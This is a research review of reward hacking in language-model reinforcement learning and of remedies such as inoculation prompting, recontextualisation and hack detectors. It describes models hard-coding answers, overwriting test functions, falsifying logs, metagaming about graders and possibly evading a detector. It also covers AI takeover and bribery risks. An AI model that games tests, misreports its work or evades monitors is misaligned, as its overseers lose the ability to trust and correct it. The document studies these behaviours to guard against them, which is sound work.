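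The researchers then had Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS models imitate 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 per cent of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5 per cent.

The two models were therefore about equally able to hack, but GPT-OSS was at least five times as likely to do so without being asked, a difference that a test of ability alone would not have shown.

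Despite this result, Qwen models are still vulnerable to flawed rewards. In *Countdown-Code*, Qwen3-8B ended up hacking the task it was trained on almost every time, though its cheating spread less to ordinary Python problems than that of two older Qwen models.

### Thinking about graders without malice

Evidence from a commercial training run points to a change that is broader than a set of tricks but narrower than bad character. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They define metagaming as reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model is in. For example, a model metagames if it wonders whether a coding task has hidden tests, and what they would catch, when the task doesn't mention any.

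Metagaming became more common during training, on tests of both ability and alignment. On the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because metagaming also increased in a task where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched more often for a grader it assumed was there. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar shift, in which a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions.

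The model never adopted a villainous persona like the "bad boy" in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and it gave no misaligned answers on two of Anthropic's tests. The rate of successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very low, so the result is limited evidence about models that hack constantly. But the low rate also means a model may become preoccupied with its grader even when training rarely rewards hacking, and a developer who tracked only the hack rate would have missed the change.

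The model showed no malice but still misbehaved. In one test, it records values that exceed a required threshold and can falsify its logs to avoid a penalty. Its instructions strongly emphasise a goal that conflicts with honesty. Late in this stage of training, it misbehaved in 95.2 per cent of attempts.

In the released version of o3, that figure was 0.7 per cent, and metagaming on the same test had fallen from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the later training gave the model better reasons for behaving well or taught it to stop writing about the grader. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent.

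### Why a model without malice could still be dangerous

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* accepts that a model that only wants to score well is safer than one that schemes for power. Developers often need few resources to give such a model what it wants. Each copy cares mainly about its own score, so one copy might report another's misconduct for a reward. Its cheating is also easier to notice, because it has to cheat on the current task and cannot wait years for a better opportunity. The essay, which describes its analysis as speculative, nevertheless identifies several ways such models could contribute to people losing control of AI.

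The most immediate danger is work that looks better than it is. A model that does careful work only where someone will check it can produce a convincing safety report with serious gaps. Capability researchers can often catch poor work by testing whether performance improves. It is harder to check whether a safety plan will work on a future system. Companies that use AI for both kinds of research might therefore make faster progress on capability than on safety and have false confidence in their safety plans.

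This danger doesn't depend on a general drive for reward, since a set of habits such as hard-coding results or playing down problems could do similar damage. Redwood Research also acknowledges that a model might do poor work on hard-to-check tasks simply because training gave it little useful feedback on them.

A model's aims could also change while it is in use. A wish to score well gives a model little guidance when nobody is scoring its work, and an ambitious assignment might lead one copy to adopt a larger goal. If copies share memory or notes, that copy could pass the goal on to others. Tests done before release would not reveal a goal acquired afterward.

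If a model is easy to satisfy, someone trying to seize power, or another AI system, could easily bribe it with reward in return for help. A sufficiently capable model might also take control from its developers to secure its reward, even if they would have given it the reward anyway. Redwood Research expects this second danger to arise only with systems far more capable than today's.

Some proposed remedies rely on the same trait that causes the problem, a model's desire to satisfy its grader. Developers could redirect such a model by improving the grader or by truthfully telling the model what they now reward. They could also promise it a high reward as long as it doesn't appear to misbehave, so that it has less reason to cheat. A model that has only learned a set of hacks might not respond to either approach, because its habits don't depend on the reward it expects.

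Yudelson and Ivanov say their result is almost no evidence against the idea that reward hacking could lead to misalignment in future models. They suspect that their models did not develop a general drive for reward partly because the models were not capable enough, since such a drive would have earned them more reward in training.

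## Whether random errors and exploitable ones do the same thing

Most of the evidence that training works despite a flawed verifier comes from random errors, while most of the evidence that such training teaches models to cheat comes from exploitable ones. To apply the first set of results to a real verifier, a developer would have to measure its error rate and assume that random and exploitable errors have the same effect at the same rate. Under that assumption, two verifiers that each accept 2 per cent of wrong outputs would be equally safe to train on.

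A reward function that always accepts the same trick is less safe than one that errs at random, because the model can learn to repeat a trick but not a random error.

### Three strategies in competition

The replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection, makes the difference concrete. Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection and derive their own version of the equation. In the standard version, the share x_i of strategy i changes at the rate

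dx_i/dt = x_i (r_i − r̄)

where r_i is the strategy's average reward and r̄ is the average reward across all strategies, weighted by their shares. It follows that the logarithm of the ratio between two strategies changes at a constant rate, r_i − r_j. The time one strategy needs to catch up with another is therefore the logarithm of their starting ratio divided by the difference in their rewards.

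In this example with invented numbers, a model attempting a programming task can succeed honestly, fail honestly, or use an exploit such as rewriting the tests. Honest success earns 0.95 on average because the verifier rejects 5 per cent of correct programs. Honest failure earns 0.02 on average, and the exploit always earns 1. On solvable tasks, the model starts with 30 per cent honest success, 69.9 per cent honest failure and 0.1 per cent exploits. On tasks beyond its ability, it starts with 99.9 per cent honest failure and 0.1 per cent exploits. The false-positive rate starts at about 2.1 per cent on both kinds of task.

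| Time | Solvable: honest success | Solvable: honest failure | Solvable: exploit | Unsolvable: honest failure | Unsolvable: exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 94.3% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| 7 | 99.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| 14 | 99.3% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 114 | 50.1% | 0.0% | 49.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

On solvable tasks, honest success outnumbers honest failure by 19 to 1 after about 4 time units. The exploit starts out 300 times rarer than honest success and earns only 0.05 more reward, so it takes ln(300)/0.05, or about 114 time units, to become as common. On unsolvable tasks, the only alternative to the exploit is honest failure, which earns 0.98 less, so the exploit becomes as common as honest failure after ln(999)/0.98, or about 7 time units.

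If errors occurred at the same 2.1 per cent rate but at random, every wrong output, including the exploit, would earn about 0.021 on average. Honest solutions would become dominant on the solvable tasks about as quickly as before, and nothing would change on the unsolvable ones.

Measuring the error rate again during training doesn't help much. At time 7, the false-positive rate is 59 per cent on solvable tasks and 50 per cent on unsolvable ones, although the model uses the exploit in only 0.5 per cent of attempts on solvable tasks and in nearly half of attempts on unsolvable ones. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts, and on solvable tasks there are hardly any wrong outputs left.

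A clean benchmark wouldn't reveal the problem either. Suppose a sealed test, where the exploit isn't available, contains equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable tasks. The model's score rises from 15 per cent to just under 50 per cent by time 14, about the best an honest model could do. By then the model would cheat on almost every unsolvable task that allowed it. The score falls only much later, when the exploit replaces honest work on solvable tasks.

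These times are not forecasts. In Rad and colleagues' own model of plain GRPO, a strategy's growth depends more heavily on its current share, so rare strategies grow much more slowly at first. With the same rewards and starting shares, the exploit would take roughly 500 time units to draw level on unsolvable tasks instead of 7. The standard equation corresponds to a version of GRPO that penalises each update for moving far from the current model. The example also treats the two kinds of task separately, whereas a real model might apply a trick learned on one kind to the other.

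The result also depends on how reliably the exploit works and on its starting share. If it succeeded 90 per cent of the time, it would earn less than honest success and never take over the solvable tasks. It would still draw level on the unsolvable ones after about 8 time units, or 14 if it succeeded half the time. An exploit that started at 0.001 per cent would need about 12 time units to draw level on unsolvable tasks, and one that the model never tried would stay at zero.

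A developer would therefore need to know how many environments contain an exploit, how hard the tasks are for the model, how likely the model is to try the exploit, and how often the exploit earns reward.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues studied a verifier with such a gap in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026). In each task, the model is given descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and has to find a logical rule that explains the difference. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it carries a red car. A weak verifier checks only whether the answer assigns the right direction to each train in the task, so it also accepts a list saying that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on.

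Helff and colleagues catch such lists by renaming the trains and cars and testing the same answer again. A real rule still works because it refers to properties such as colour, but a list of names fails. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the weak verifier but fails the renamed version.

They then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with the weak verifier and one with the stricter test. In the run with the weak verifier, the two scores stayed close until about step 250. After that, the weak verifier's reward kept rising while the stricter score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero.

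A check of the weak verifier during the first 250 steps would have found few errors of this kind. At step 250, the model's answers changed while the verifier stayed the same. The experiment is good evidence that the gap in the verifier caused the shortcuts, though it compares only two runs on one type of task.

Helff and colleagues also tested released models on 1,000 of these tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and the open model Olmo 3 32B, solved almost the same share of tasks at every level under the stricter test.

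| Difficulty | Solved by GPT-5 nano | Solved by Olmo 3 32B | Shortcuts by GPT-5 nano | Shortcuts by Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99% | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 74% | 68% | 37 | 0 |
| Medium | 12% | 11% | 147 | 0 |
| Hard | 3% | 2% | 184 | 0 |

When GPT-5 nano failed a hard task, it had usually tried a shortcut, while Olmo 3 32B never did. These models would look interchangeable on a benchmark that reported only the number of tasks solved. GPT-5 nano's shortcuts also became more common as the tasks got harder, as we would expect from the three-strategy example.

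Olmo 3 32B failed just as often but didn't cheat, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the results. Extra reasoning seems to matter too. GPT-5 mini produced no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and more than 80 at the highest, even though it also solved more tasks at higher settings. A model that searches longer may be more likely to find a shortcut.

Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in the models they believe were trained without RLVR, and they conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from their training runs, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and nobody outside the company knows whether its verifiers had a similar gap. GPT-5 nano also accounts for nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts they counted.

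### Rewarding a word

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose correct answers a program can always compute. The table shows how often the trained models solved new sums on a single attempt. Before training, the models solved about 21 and 16 per cent with the same sampling setting as in training.

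| Errors in the verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

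Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered the models' scores by 3 and 6 points, whereas accepting any response that contained one particular word lowered them by between 21 and 92 points. Egashira and colleagues found that performance could collapse completely even when the false-positive rate was very low at the start, so measuring that rate or J before training would not have given much warning.

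The two words had different effects because each came with a different way of working through a problem. Models rewarded for "Certainly" started their responses with the word and mostly still reasoned correctly. Their progress stalled because nearly every response then earned the reward. Models rewarded for "python" began writing code they could not run and making up the result.

To predict which phrases would do the most damage, Egashira and colleagues calculated each phrase's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that responses containing it receive under a correct verifier. This is positive if those responses tend to be better than the others and negative if worse. They then trained models using about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers.

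Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to an early plateau. Among phrases with a negative one, common phrases led to collapse and rare ones tended to die out. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but before training they appeared in 12.8 and 5.9 per cent of responses respectively. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating the prompt and solved 2 per cent of the sums. The model rewarded for "let me verify" stopped using the phrase and solved 89 per cent.

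This pattern resembles the race in the three-strategy example. If the model learns to solve the sums before the trigger becomes common, using the trigger earns little extra reward. But a twofold difference in starting share mattered much more here than it would in the standard replicator equation, so Rad and colleagues' version, which gives common strategies a larger head start, may be closer to what happened.

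Training sometimes went worse when the verifier made fewer errors. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer misgraded fewer responses than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it went worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. This was probably because the one-sided reward pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

Making the errors less reliable helped. When a response containing "python" earned the undeserved reward only 80 per cent of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 per cent, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Correct answers always earned the reward, so once the models could solve the problems, they earned more by answering correctly than by using an exploit that worked half the time.

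Egashira and colleagues also tried using the correct verifier for one step in ten. This largely restored scores on a clean test in the runs that had levelled off early, but in most cases the models kept producing the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. Saying "Certainly" is harmless, but a clean test would also miss a harmful habit that left the answers correct.

### Bugs that pass once and tricks that pass everywhere

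A systematic error can also go largely unexploited. The weak programming tests that Zhang studied always accepted the same wrong programs, yet they barely affected the model's final score. Zhang later trained two other small models for 800 steps, twice as long as before, and the share of rewarded programs that were wrong still didn't grow. The evidence is strong for one model, but the experiment could have missed a modest rise in the other.

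One possible reason is that a wrong program that passes the tests gets the same reward as a correct one, so under the replicator equation their ratio should stay the same during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence class" for outputs that a verifier scores alike.

The equation doesn't explain everything Zhang found. In 12 to 14 per cent of the groups with at least one passing program, all the passing programs were wrong. Those groups reinforced only wrong programs, so the equation predicts that wrong programs should have spread, but Zhang detected no growth in the share of such groups.

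Measuring errors like these before training helps predict which problems will have more of them during training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. Problems with more of these errors before training also had more during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean that the problems ranked in exactly the same order both times).

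In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied a case where programs could earn undeserved reward through ordinary bugs or through hard-coding, a trick that worked on many problems. They showed Qwen3 models some of the tests for each programming problem and rewarded any program that passed them. At first, programs that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones mostly contained ordinary mistakes. Clear cases of hard-coding were much rarer, but hard-coding eventually became dominant.

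A likely reason is that a particular bug passes only on a problem it happens to fit, whereas hard-coding works wherever the model can see the tests. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that estimates how much rewarding a hack on one problem increases hacking on others. The largest estimated effect came from a problem that involved counting the ways to colour a grid. In one response, the model returned memorised answers for three grid sizes and zero for all others.

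An audit that only counts faulty tasks does not distinguish random errors from exploitable ones. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) calls a task hackable if its tests accept a code change that behaves differently from the correct fix. By that definition, a task whose tests miss one obscure bug counts the same as a task whose tests the model can overwrite.

### When hacking takes over

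Deng and colleagues ran 325 training runs, using models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Besides problems that had visible tests, they used a version in which the model could pass by writing its own test function. They recorded the first step at which at least half of the sampled programs were hacks.

Hacking did not necessarily become dominant sooner in models that hacked more often before training. The exploit rate was therefore not enough to predict when hacking would dominate, even though it is a more specific measure than the verifier's overall error rate.

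Generating more programs for each problem could make hacking dominant earlier, because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit that training can then reinforce.

The order of the problems also affected how soon hacking became dominant. Putting easy problems first, a common way to organise training, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this concentrates the hard problems late in training, where correct programs are rare and compete little with hacks. With four orderings chosen using the simulator, hacking became dominant 96.6 per cent later on average than with four more ordinary orderings. The problems and loopholes were the same, so an error rate averaged over the whole training set could not have predicted the difference.

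The results also depended heavily on chance. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the typical takeover time in five other runs with identical settings, their predictions were off by 24 per cent on average. A single run without much hacking is therefore weak evidence that a set-up is safe, at least for small models like these.

### Models that never find the exploit

Some models do not learn to exploit a flawed reward through reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B began hacking only after imitating another model's solutions. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, rewarding the word "python" ruined two models but had no visible effect on a third. That model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was unaffected because it never wrote the word during training. The verifier had the same flaw for all three models, but its false-positive rate for the third was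 zero.

Some exploits are also hard to carry out. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that accepted any response whose length fell within a certain range, but the models mostly failed to hit that range reliably. The false-positive rate usually stayed below 30 per cent, and training only slowed down. The tolerance view is roughly right for exploits like this one, even though the errors are systematic.

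A verifier can look accurate on ordinary answers even when exploiting it is much easier than solving the task. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built a mathematics verifier that accepted the correct answer or any negative number. Their models learned to work through a problem as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. They argue that models hack when exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the task.

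When researchers tell a model about an exploit, their experiment doesn't test whether the model would have found one itself. Jose and Stastny described the hacks in their prompts, so their results show what can happen after a model discovers a hack, but not how often models discover one.

A model that hasn't found an exploit may still find it with more training. Olmo 3 32B produced no shortcuts on Helff and colleagues' 1,000 tasks, but Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, produced 13. That is a small number, and the tasks may not have resembled those in its training. But the smaller Olmo model that Helff and colleagues trained themselves also showed almost no sign of the shortcut for 250 steps, so a developer who stopped checking then would have missed it.

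## Whether capability can be kept while the disposition is changed

If capability and disposition are separate results of training, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other. They could keep the flawed examples or rewards and still produce a model that cheats less, or train only on honest answers and get one that cheats more. By the end of 2025, researchers had reported both results. The evidence is stronger for models that learn by imitation than for models that learn by reinforcement, where changing the instructions also affects what the model practises.

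### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad examples in a training set and changes the instructions that accompany them. Suppose each example pairs a programming problem with a solution that hard-codes the expected test results. The developer adds a request to every problem for code that works only on those tests, then trains the model to imitate the solutions. The developer leaves the request out when the model goes into use. If the method works, the model has learned to hard-code results when asked to, so it rarely does so in use because users rarely ask for it.

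Two groups developed the method at the same time, and in October 2025 both published papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began with harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to simple mathematics problems, rewritten in capitalised Spanish, and the model then answered unrelated requests in capitalised Spanish too. When they put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, a model trained on the same answers replied in English, often still in capitals. When the sentence was about capital letters instead, the model replied in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

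Their explanation is that training on a behaviour changes a model less when the model already gives that behaviour a high probability. In a choice between two behaviours, each imitated example raises the log-odds of the behaviour it shows in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave to it. With invented numbers, if a model hard-codes 1 per cent of its answers to an ordinary prompt, 1 − p is 0.99 for an example of hard-coding. If the model hard-codes 80 per cent of the time when asked to in the added line, 1 − p is only 0.20 for the same example. The added line does not make valid Python syntax more probable, so the model still learns that syntax at nearly full strength.

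To test the explanation, Tan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish whenever the prompt called it Bob. The prompt "You are Bob" then protected against learning Spanish about as well as an explicit sentence did. When they linked the name Alice to capital letters in the same way, the protection was much weaker, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

They also tried the method on emergent misalignment, using three sets of examples: insecure code, the dialogues from *School of Reward Hacks*, and a new set in which the assistant expresses odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misalignment from all three. The inoculated models did not score significantly worse than the others on general tests of alignment and instruction following, but they still wrote insecure code without being asked.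 The sentence suppressed the bad character but not the coding habit because it described only the character. A developer who used it on examples of test tampering might get a model that still tampers with tests but behaves well elsewhere.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to reduce the cheating itself and also measured skill. They trained Qwen 2 7B on MBPP problems whose solutions all hard-coded a value to pass one visible test. They counted a new solution as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests. Inoculation reduced hacking and increased the share of correct solutions, compared with ordinary training on the same examples. With two of the four prompts, the model solved more problems than before training, although none of the solutions it trained on were honest. Wichers and colleagues think the examples still taught it valid syntax and how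 to follow instructions. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, worked much less well, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

The method can also recover accuracy that a model would otherwise lose to misleading labels. In a task on restaurant reviews, the training data gave high scores to every review that mentioned ambience and low scores to all the others. Llama 3 8B learned this false rule and did badly on reviews where the pattern was reversed. When the training prompts stated the rule, the model relied on it less afterwards, and the best prompt restored most of the lost accuracy.

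However, small changes in wording can matter a lot. In another task, users in the training data always proposed correct answers to problems about greatest common divisors, and Gemma 2B learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training reduced this habit, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Most of the prompts that worked also slightly lowered accuracy on the divisor problems.

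A developer can partly predict which prompts will work by measuring how strongly each one brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. The correlation between that measure and the later protection ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined. The check failed for Qwen 2 7B, which had not learned to follow instructions. The developer also has to know what behaviour to describe in the prompt, which is difficult if nobody has noticed the loophole. In preliminary tests, longer training weakened the protection, possibly because it overrode the model's original understanding of the prompt. This matters for reinforcement learning, which neither group tested.

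### One prompt for writing, another for learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, so the prompt influences which answers it tries. The prompt also sets the context in which training makes those answers more or less likely. Researchers can use one prompt to generate the answers and a different one when training on them.

| Method | Prompt when the model writes an answer | Prompt when training updates the model |
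|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Inoculation prompting | Invites hacking | Invites hacking |
| Recontextualisation | Ordinary | Invites hacking |
| *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* | Invites hacking | Ordinary |

In recontextualisation, the model answers an ordinary prompt x, and the verifier scores the answer y. The experimenters then replace x with a version x′ that permits or requests the exploit, and update the model as if y had been a response to x′. Where ordinary training responds to a high reward by increasing log π(y | x), the log-probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, recontextualisation increases log π(y | x′). The verifier still makes the same mistakes, but when the model discovers a hack, the reward mainly strengthens its tendency to hack when the prompt permits or requests it.

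Wichers and colleagues describe this procedure as a way to extend inoculation to reinforcement learning. Azarbal and colleagues tested the idea in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025) and, according to Tan and colleagues, found that it can reduce specification gaming, or exploiting flaws in a stated objective.

Having the model write its answers under the ordinary prompt should also help preserve skill. If the prompt asks for hacks, the model may hack in nearly every attempt. Almost every answer in a group then earns the full reward, so the advantages are close to zero, and the model gets little practice at the real task. Under the ordinary prompt, it keeps attempting the task honestly as long as it hasn't learned to hack.

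### Honest answers and more hacking

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), also by Azarbal with two colleagues, uses the reverse arrangement. The experimenters asked a model for hacks, kept only its honest outputs, and trained on them without the request. The trained model hacked more, even though every retained output was correct. Tan and colleagues attribute the increase to removing the context that explained the model's behaviour.

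A filter that checks only the final program can leave reasoning about how to pass the test in the training data. For example, a prompt might ask for a function that returns the largest even number in a list and tell the model that only passing the test matters. The model writes in its reasoning that the test expects 8 and that returning 8 would be enough, but then writes a correct function because the problem is easy. The filter keeps the response. Once the experimenters remove the instruction from the prompt, training on this response teaches the model to reason about what would satisfy the test when it gets an ordinary request. On a harder problem, that reasoning may lead it to hard-code the answer.

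This result depends on where the answers came from. In *Countdown-Code*, by contrast, nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from its demonstrations, and the model trained on the rest hardly hacked. Filtering by outcome may therefore be enough when the remaining answers come from a model that was trying to solve the task, but not when that model was looking for a trick.

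### Catching hacks during training

A benchmark from late 2025, which Khalifa and colleagues cite as earlier work, compared several ways to stop a small model from overwriting its tests. The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 LeetCode problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could replace that function with its own. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of attempts. It typically discovered the loophole within 80 to 100 steps, and by the end of training it hacked in about 79 per cent of attempts on new problems. In another 14 per cent, it wrote a correct solution but also replaced the test function.

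The experimenters used a detector to flag hacks during training. They either subtracted a penalty from the reward for flagged answers or screened those answers out so that they had no effect on the model. They also tried inoculation prompting. They ran each setting three times and compared coding performance with a no-hack baseline on problems without the loophole.

| Intervention | Hacking after training | Coding performance |
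|---|---|---|
| Penalty, perfect detector | About 0% | Above the baseline |
| Screening, perfect detector | 0.9% | Above the baseline |
| Penalty, language-model judge | Largely contained | Well below that with a perfect detector |
| Screening, language-model judge | Took over in two of three runs | Well below that with a perfect detector |
| Inoculation prompting | From low to almost complete, depending on the run | Reduced, most of all with the prompt that best limited hacking |

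Penalties based on a perfect detector removed the hacking, and the model still learned to program. This shows that a model can learn to program without hacking, although it required correcting the flawed reward. These runs unexpectedly did better than the baseline, and the reason is unclear.

Screening with a perfect detector removed every wrong solution that passed by replacing the tests, but kept correct solutions that also replaced them. Attempts to overwrite the tests therefore kept increasing, and a few became full hacks. The usual definition of reward hacking excludes tampering alongside a correct solution, so a detector built on that definition lets the model keep training on solutions that tamper with the tests.

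Across all the runs with a detector, the detector's accuracy correlated strongly with coding performance, at 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties, but had no significant relationship with hacking. False alarms lower skill because they discard or punish honest work, but hacking depends on whether enough hacks get past the detector to make hacking rewarding. The language-model judge was right only about half the time during training, yet it caught roughly 85 to 95 per cent of the hacks. Most runs ended with either hardly any hacking or a rate of 40 to 60 per cent, so three runs per setting could easily miss a relationship between accuracy and hacking.

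A short calculation explains one of the failures. A correct answer earned 3 points, and any answer in the right format earned another 0.5. A detected hack lost 3 points, leaving it with 0.5, the same as an honest failure. But a detector that catches 90 per cent of hacks lets the other 10 per cent earn 3.5, so hacking earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

on average. It still paid better than failing honestly. More generally, if a successful answer earns R and the detector catches a fraction c of hacks, the penalty must exceed R/c to make hacking worse than failure. Here that is about 3.3 points. A penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average for hacking to −0.1, but every false alarm would also have cost an honest answer more.

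The model may also learn to evade the detector. In runs where hacking took over, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 points over training. In one of these runs, the model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the detector was much less accurate on long answers. There were too few such runs to show that the model had learned to evade detection, but it could exploit this weakness by writing longer answers.

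### Four remedies in *Countdown-Code*

Khalifa and colleagues tested their remedies on Qwen2.5-7B after it had learned to imitate demonstrations that included hacks. Every remedy held the hacking rate below 20 per cent, but they affected the true reward, the share of arithmetic problems the model actually solved, very differently.

| Remedy | Hacking | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | At most 4% |
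| Mild instruction not to change the tests | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Strict instruction not to change the tests | Below 20% | Fell to 0 |
| Penalty for detected hacks | Below 20% | Recovered and kept rising |
| Inoculation prompting | Almost none without the added instruction | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Hacks removed from the demonstrations | Near zero | About 78% |

The strict instruction produced a model that cheated little but solved nothing. A developer who looked only at the hack rate would have counted it as a success. When every answer in a group fails, GRPO can reinforce only the format, which may be why the model did not recover.

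Khalifa and colleagues subtracted a penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 for a detected hack. Larger penalties worked better, as a comparison of average rewards would suggest. A model that can solve 78 per cent of the problems gets an average reward of 0.78 by working honestly. By hacking, it would get 0.75 with the smallest penalty and 0.25 with the largest. On a problem it can't solve, however, it gets more reward by hacking than by failing honestly, even with the largest penalty.

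The penalties also reduced cheating on other programming tasks. As the penalty increased, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38 to 15 per cent on HumanEval and from 14 to 3 per cent on LeetCode problems. But the HumanEval figure was only 3 per cent before any of this training, so the penalties left some of the acquired cheating in place.

These penalties were practical because every hack in *Countdown-Code* involves editing a file, which a simple file comparison can detect. Removing hacks from the demonstrations requires checking every answer against the true task, but only once, before training. Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering where that check is possible and penalties otherwise. Neither remedy helps with an exploit that leaves no obvious trace and that nobody can tell apart from a good answer.

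The inoculation instruction described exactly how to override the checking code. With it in the prompt during training, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B both hacked in nearly every attempt. When it was removed, both almost stopped hacking. Inoculation had more uneven results in the Qwen3-4B benchmark. The difference might come from the model, the instruction's wording, or the earlier imitation stage, in which Qwen2.5-7B had seen thousands of honest solutions. In both experiments, inoculation somewhat reduced performance on the real task.

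### Contrary results on misalignment

Besides reducing hacking, inoculation is supposed to prevent broad misalignment. Anthropic's November 2025 study reported that it did this in a model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce the result with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They trained it six times, changing only the end of the system prompt. One version asked the model to hack, one said hacking was acceptable, one told it not to hack, and one described hacking as misaligned. Of the other two, one added a neutral sentence and one added nothing.

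The model learned to hack in all six runs, fastest when the prompt encouraged it. The most misaligned runs on Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague used inoculation prompts, the opposite of what Anthropic reported. These two tests accounted for most of the misalignment in the other experiments.

This result is weak evidence that inoculation does harm, because each prompt was run only once. Golechha and colleagues also used a KL penalty, which they later came to think reduces misalignment. In their main experiment with the same model and penalty, the average misalignment score was only 4.3 per cent, so even an effective method would have had little misalignment to prevent. They describe their results as less clear than Anthropic's.

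Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment with a late warning against hacking also gave little support to the theory. If permission to hack makes hacking weaker evidence of a model's character, a prohibition should make it stronger evidence. But the only change in their models' behaviour was slightly more hacking on one benchmark.

The warning may have come too late to be a fair test. According to Tan and colleagues, training has a large effect when it rewards behaviour the model would not expect under the current prompt, but these models were soon hacking as usual despite the warning. A stronger test would introduce the warning before the model had discovered any hacks. Golechha and colleagues' run with the sentence describing hacking as misaligned comes closer, and it was not among the most misaligned on those two tests. But it was a single run with a model that showed little misalignment under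 any prompt.

### When the suppressed behaviour returns

Inoculated models can still show the unwanted behaviour under some conditions. Tan and colleagues brought misalignment back fairly easily in models inoculated against the effects of insecure code. A short system prompt about the security of the model's code was enough, even though it contained no instruction to be malicious and had not appeared in training. They suggest that the model may learn to show the trait only when a contextual trigger is present, which would explain why it looks well behaved without it.

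Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-4.1. They trained it on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" sentence, then tested it with several other system prompts. For comparison, they gave the same prompts to the original GPT-4.1 and to a version trained on secure code without inoculation. The inoculated model gave misaligned answers under some entirely benign prompts, so the trigger is broader than the sentence used in training. Companies usually give a deployed model their own system prompt, so a test without one could miss misalignment that appears in use.

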